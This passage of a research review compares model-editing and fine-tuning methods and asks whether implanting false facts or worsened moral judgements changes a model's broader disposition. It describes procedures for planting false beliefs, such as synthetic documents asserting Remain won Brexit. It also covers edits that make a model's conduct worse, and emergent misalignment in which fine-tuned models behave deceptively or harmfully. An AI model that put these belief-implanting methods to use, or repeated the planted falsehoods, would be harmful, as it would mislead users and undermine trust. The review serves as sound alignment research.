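Edits that target a model's behaviour can change it. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) replaced the fact triple with a moral scenario and the model's response to it. Some edits changed what the model would do, such as whether it would give its teammates credit for a group project. Others changed its judgement of an action. The researchers tested edits towards both better and worse conduct on 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets.

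Both kinds of edit usually worked in the scenario they targeted. A single edit could also change the model's share of morally correct answers across other scenarios, which Huang and colleagues describe as a shift in overall moral alignment. Answers about justice and virtue were the easiest to change, and answers about duties were more resistant. The changes in other scenarios are a problem for the case made in *CounterMoral*, which presents editing as a way to adapt particular moral judgements to different cultures without side effects in other areas of knowledge.

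A wider change in answers may occur simply because the edit makes the word "wrong" more probable after many descriptions, not just the edited one, as happens with loud facts. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong actions, a model that always answered "wrong" would score 50 percent, so a fall towards that level would show only that the model had stopped distinguishing right actions from wrong ones. Consistent changes in open-ended answers and across differently worded questions would be better evidence of a new disposition.

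Huang and colleagues also report that Llama 3 8B kept its general abilities after ROME edits meant to worsen its conduct. Its score fell from 62.2 to 61.8 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 85.2 to 84.6 percent on textual inference. The mathematics result is less useful because the scoring was probably too lenient to detect a loss. Before editing, the model scored 99.6 percent on GSM8K, far above the 77.9 percent that Chen and colleagues measured for a similar Llama model. The other tests suggest that these edits changed moral answers without a general collapse in ability.

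This result is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a changed disposition with competence intact, but the edits themselves were about conduct. It shows that a small change to the weights can affect many moral answers, but leaves open whether an edit about a city or an athlete would do the same. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) uses a design that could help distinguish a change in priorities from damaged competence. It varies how many people benefit from breaking a commitment and how strong the commitment is, and scores the model's factual answers separately from its agreement with a chosen policy. If the same test were run after ordinary factual edits, a change in priorities with no loss of factual accuracy would be hard to explain as damaged competence.

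## Changing the same fact by other means

If teaching a model the same fact in another way does less damage, the editing method is part of the cause. Several groups have compared locate-and-edit methods with other ways of teaching a fact, or varied the training while keeping the fact fixed.

### Teaching a fact through documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of generated texts in which the new fact is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach false facts to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one fact per copy of the model. One of them was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

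1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each kind, write them and revise them.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model with LoRA to predict this text, much as in its original training.

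Each fact therefore takes about 20 million tokens of generated text, while ROME needs one short statement. The long description also specifies some details that a bare edit does not, such as whether the year is still the same length if gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues taught models 24 false facts with documents, with the best of 20 persuasive prompts, and with AlphaEdit, for which they split each description into single-sentence edits. They measured "belief depth", a term that covers only the model's behaviour and internal states. They checked whether the model used the fact in tasks that depended on it indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models taught with documents or prompts usually used the fact, except when it was among the most absurd, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't.

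Prompted models often gave up the false fact when challenged, while document-trained models usually kept to it. The researchers told each model that its training had included a falsehood and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference to a document-trained Qwen3-32B, which switched between the false and true versions while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

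The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed for facts with a short subject and a short object. A claim such as "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent" fits that format poorly. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not help, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Variety matters more. When Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones.

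The facts that were hard to implant were those that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. The probability that a model assigned to a false answer before this training explained about 60 percent of the variation in most belief scores. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on a smaller Llama model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

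Document training can also make a model bring up the subject of a false fact when asked a more general question. One model was trained on the false fact that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval. When asked in general terms how the US regulator evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model brought up Relyvrio. This resembles the "loud facts" that ROME produces. The two methods change the weights very differently, so heavy emphasis on one fact may be enough to cause the effect.

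Mixing in web pages reduced the effect, as did starting every document with a fixed marker that the model was not trained to predict. The model could then learn to mention the subject only after the marker. With both measures, it still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

### Stories that require reasoning

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* pairs each new fact with one story and trains the model to reason with the fact. If the new fact is that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's, the model writes questions that require this fact as an intermediate step, such as "What is the slogan of the company Robert Sterling runs?" A copy of the model that is given the story answers the questions. A second copy, which usually isn't given the story, learns through LoRA to match the first copy's output probabilities.

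The table compares this with other methods on Qwen3-32B, with the model answering without writing out its reasoning. The realistic updates are changes such as new office holders, and most involve invented people. The counterfactual updates come from MQUAKE and include claims such as "Japan's official language is Swedish." "Consequences" are multi-step questions whose answers depend on the new facts. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

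| Method | Realistic: consequences | Realistic: neighbouring facts | Counterfactual: consequences | Counterfactual: neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 97.0 | – | 96.5 |
| ROME | 3.0 | 76.3 | 11.7 | 69.9 |
| MEMIT | 3.6 | 80.7 | 12.8 | 75.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 4.3 | 85.9 | 17.6 | 76.1 |
| fine-tuning on direct questions | 86.5 | 88.4 | 23.7 | 52.7 |
| stories and reasoning | 93.8 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 83.3 |

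The same realistic updates lowered the model's score on neighbouring facts by about 21 points with ROME and 7 with stories, so much of ROME's damage here came from the method. The kind of fact also mattered, since ordinary fine-tuning did less damage than ROME with realistic updates but considerably more with counterfactual ones.

Counterfactual facts were also less stable when the model reasoned in writing. A model trained with stories but only on final answers scored 89.0 percent on consequences without written reasoning and 43.6 percent with it. It once recalled that Japan's official language was Swedish, but answered "Japanese" because that was the language "in reality". Training on the reasoning as well as the answers raised the score with written reasoning to 83.0 percent, but sometimes made the model apply new facts where they did not belong. One model, asked who leads the home country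 of the band The Fireballs, correctly identified the United States, then switched to the Dominican Republic and named its invented new president.

MMLU scores barely changed after training. Qwen3-32B scored 86.8 percent before and between 86.1 and 86.8 percent after, and Llama 3.1 70B stayed within 0.1 points of its original 85.1 percent. These tests covered only the story method, so they cannot show how much general ability the same models would have lost with ROME or MEMIT.

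### Holding the other probabilities still

Even a change to the training objective alone can make a large difference. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a higher probability for the new answer, and nothing stops it from rearranging the probabilities of all the other words. Jeong and colleagues designed KLOD to limit both effects. For a new answer with probability p, it minimizes

max(0, log(0.85/0.15) − log(p/(1 − p))) + 0.6·D₁ + 1.2·D₂

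The first term becomes zero when p reaches 0.85, so raising p further brings no benefit. D₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the relative probabilities of all the other tokens before and after the edit. D₂ compares the full predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60, "Lyon" 0.20 and "Rome" 0.01, and an edit raises "Rome" to 0.85. If the other answers keep their proportions, "Paris" falls to about 0.09 and "Lyon" to about 0.03, so "Paris" is still three times as probable as "Lyon".

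After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, KLOD preserved 44.8 percent of the model's original predictions on unrelated prompts, while the fine-tuning method LocFT-BF preserved 1.9 percent. The average score on five ability tests fell from 62.1 before editing to 60.8 with KLOD and 41.9 with LocFT-BF. Both methods trained the same matrix on the same facts, and nearly every edit succeeded on its own prompt, so the training objective must have caused most of the lost ability. KLOD's edits carried over to fewer rewordings than LocFT-BF's on Llama 3 (47.4 against 55.8 percent) but to more on Qwen2.5 (68.1 against 55.2 percent). Even with KLOD, more than half of the unrelated predictions changed in both models.

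*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a less informative comparison of AlphaEdit, LoRA and an unlearning method adapted to replace facts rather than only remove them. It concludes that LoRA is unreliable and that AlphaEdit learns well from few examples. But on Llama 3 8B with ten examples, AlphaEdit scored 25 percent on questions with four options, the same as guessing, and the other two methods scored 16.7 percent. The paper's review of open-ended answers is more useful. Unwanted changes to related facts made up 35 percent of recorded failures after editing and 15 percent after unlearning, while incomplete removal of the old fact was more common after unlearning. The paper contradicts itself on whether edits to broad concepts or edits to specific ones more often spread too far.

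### When the old fact survives

A model's behavior can also depend on how it learns a fact. Earlier work found that fine-tuning a model on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make it misaligned in unrelated areas, meaning that it behaves in harmful or deceptive ways its developers did not intend. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on harmless falsehoods has the same effect.

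They first trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, for example, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and one of the most extreme was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. About 4 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the mildest errors in mathematics, compared with over 60 percent after training on the most extreme.

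The next experiment is closer to knowledge editing. The researchers started with 20 facts and kept the 12 for which the untrained model clearly represented the true version. For each fact, they used LoRA to train a separate copy of the model on a false version. In the false version of Brexit, Remain won the 2016 referendum by 52 to 48 percent and Britain stayed in the European Union. The training questions ranged from requests to explain the referendum briefly to requests to plan a weekend trip from London to Paris.

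Every trained model stated its false fact, so the answers alone could not show whether the true version remained inside. To measure that, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a linear probe that scores how true a statement looks from the model's internal state, and computed

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. Suppose the true statements about Brexit average 1.2, the false ones 0.4, and s is 0.5. The surviving belief is then 1.6, and the model still represents the truth although it states the falsehood. If the averages were 0.3 and 0.7, the result would be −0.8, and the falsehood would have taken the truth's place.

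Models that still represented the truth more strongly gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Across the facts, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another set, from the UK AI Security Institute. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the conflict between a model's statements and what it represents as true causes the misalignment.

The model trained on a falsehood about Pluto was an exception. It was more misaligned than expected from its surviving belief, and the researchers offer no explanation. They exclude Pluto when they repeat the figure of 0.96 in a later comparison. The second correlation, 0.77, is also imprecise because it is based on only twelve facts, and is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93.

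### The same falsehood in a coherent world

A correlation across facts cannot show whether the misalignment comes from the model's surviving belief in the truth or from the nature of the facts. The falsehoods included claims about mitochondria and the largest ocean, where the truth is deeply entrenched and a false statement is unusually absurd. That absurdity could cause the misalignment directly.

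Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore taught each falsehood in two ways. For the first set of training answers, they told a model to answer incorrectly based on the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They removed the instructions before training, so the trained model saw only the questions and answers.

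On the Institute's questions, the coherent world produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and about the same for mitochondria. On the other set, it produced less for all 12. It also left most of the models with a surviving belief below zero. Even at the same surviving belief, misalignment rose more slowly with the coherent world, so surviving belief does not capture everything that affects misalignment. The difference between the two sets was large for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and negligible for some others.

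This is good evidence that the way a model learns a fact affects its behavior, because the claim, the model and the training method were the same. It is less clear which feature of the text was responsible. A simple word-counting classifier could tell the two sets of answers apart 89 percent of the time, but only 60 percent for a fact it had not seen. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that persona vectors, internal directions associated with character traits, cannot distinguish the sets either, but their detailed results show more sycophancy in the first set for all seven facts they checked. The instruction to assert the claim without qualification could explain this difference.

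Models trained on the true versions of the facts stayed near the original rate of misaligned answers. This is close to a control that most editing studies lack, in which the model is trained on an answer it already gives. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions also differed. Those for the true answers told the model that it knew the fact with complete confidence, while those for the first false set told it to answer incorrectly.

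General damage does not seem to explain the result. The researchers tested the models' abilities for two of the facts, Brexit and Germany's legalization of cannabis, and MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the original. Models trained on the first false set scored about five to eight points lower on instruction following than the true versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly for Brexit and fell for cannabis. This study comes closer than the earlier ones to showing a factual change that alters a model's disposition but leaves its knowledge intact, though the models lost some competence.

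Another possible explanation is that the model learns what kind of speaker would give such answers. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (December 2025) fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. Similarly, when a model is trained to give confident answers that contradict what it still represents as true, the surviving belief may help it identify the speaker as dishonest, and the misalignment would come from imitating that speaker.

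### What a test of ROME and MEMIT would need

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only LoRA fine-tuning, not ROME or MEMIT, so their result is not evidence that a locate-and-edit change to a single fact makes a model misaligned.

If ROME leaves the old fact in place, as edits to traced components did in Guo and colleagues' tests, surviving belief should be high. Misalignment should then also be high, according to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' account. But misalignment could be low because ROME acts mainly when the prompt names the subject, so it may hardly affect answers to unrelated questions, and because it never trains the model to write whole answers around a falsehood.

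A direct test would be to write the same twelve falsehoods into separate copies of Qwen3.6-27B with the corrected version of ROME and with MEMIT, and compare them with copies trained by LoRA on the two sets of answers. Researchers would measure how much belief in the truth survives in layers after the edit, then count misaligned answers on both sets of unrelated questions. They would also need to check that each edited model produces the falsehood in free-form text, since a failed edit would leave the truth in place too. Broad claims such as the one about Brexit would probably take several edits.

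The test would also need two controls: an edit of the same size that strengthens the true answer, and a matched random change. If misalignment were greater the more strongly a model still believed the old fact, under every method, and neither control produced misalignment, the likely cause would be the conflict between the old and new facts. If ROME left the old fact in place and the model's behavior did not change, training on false answers would be a better explanation.
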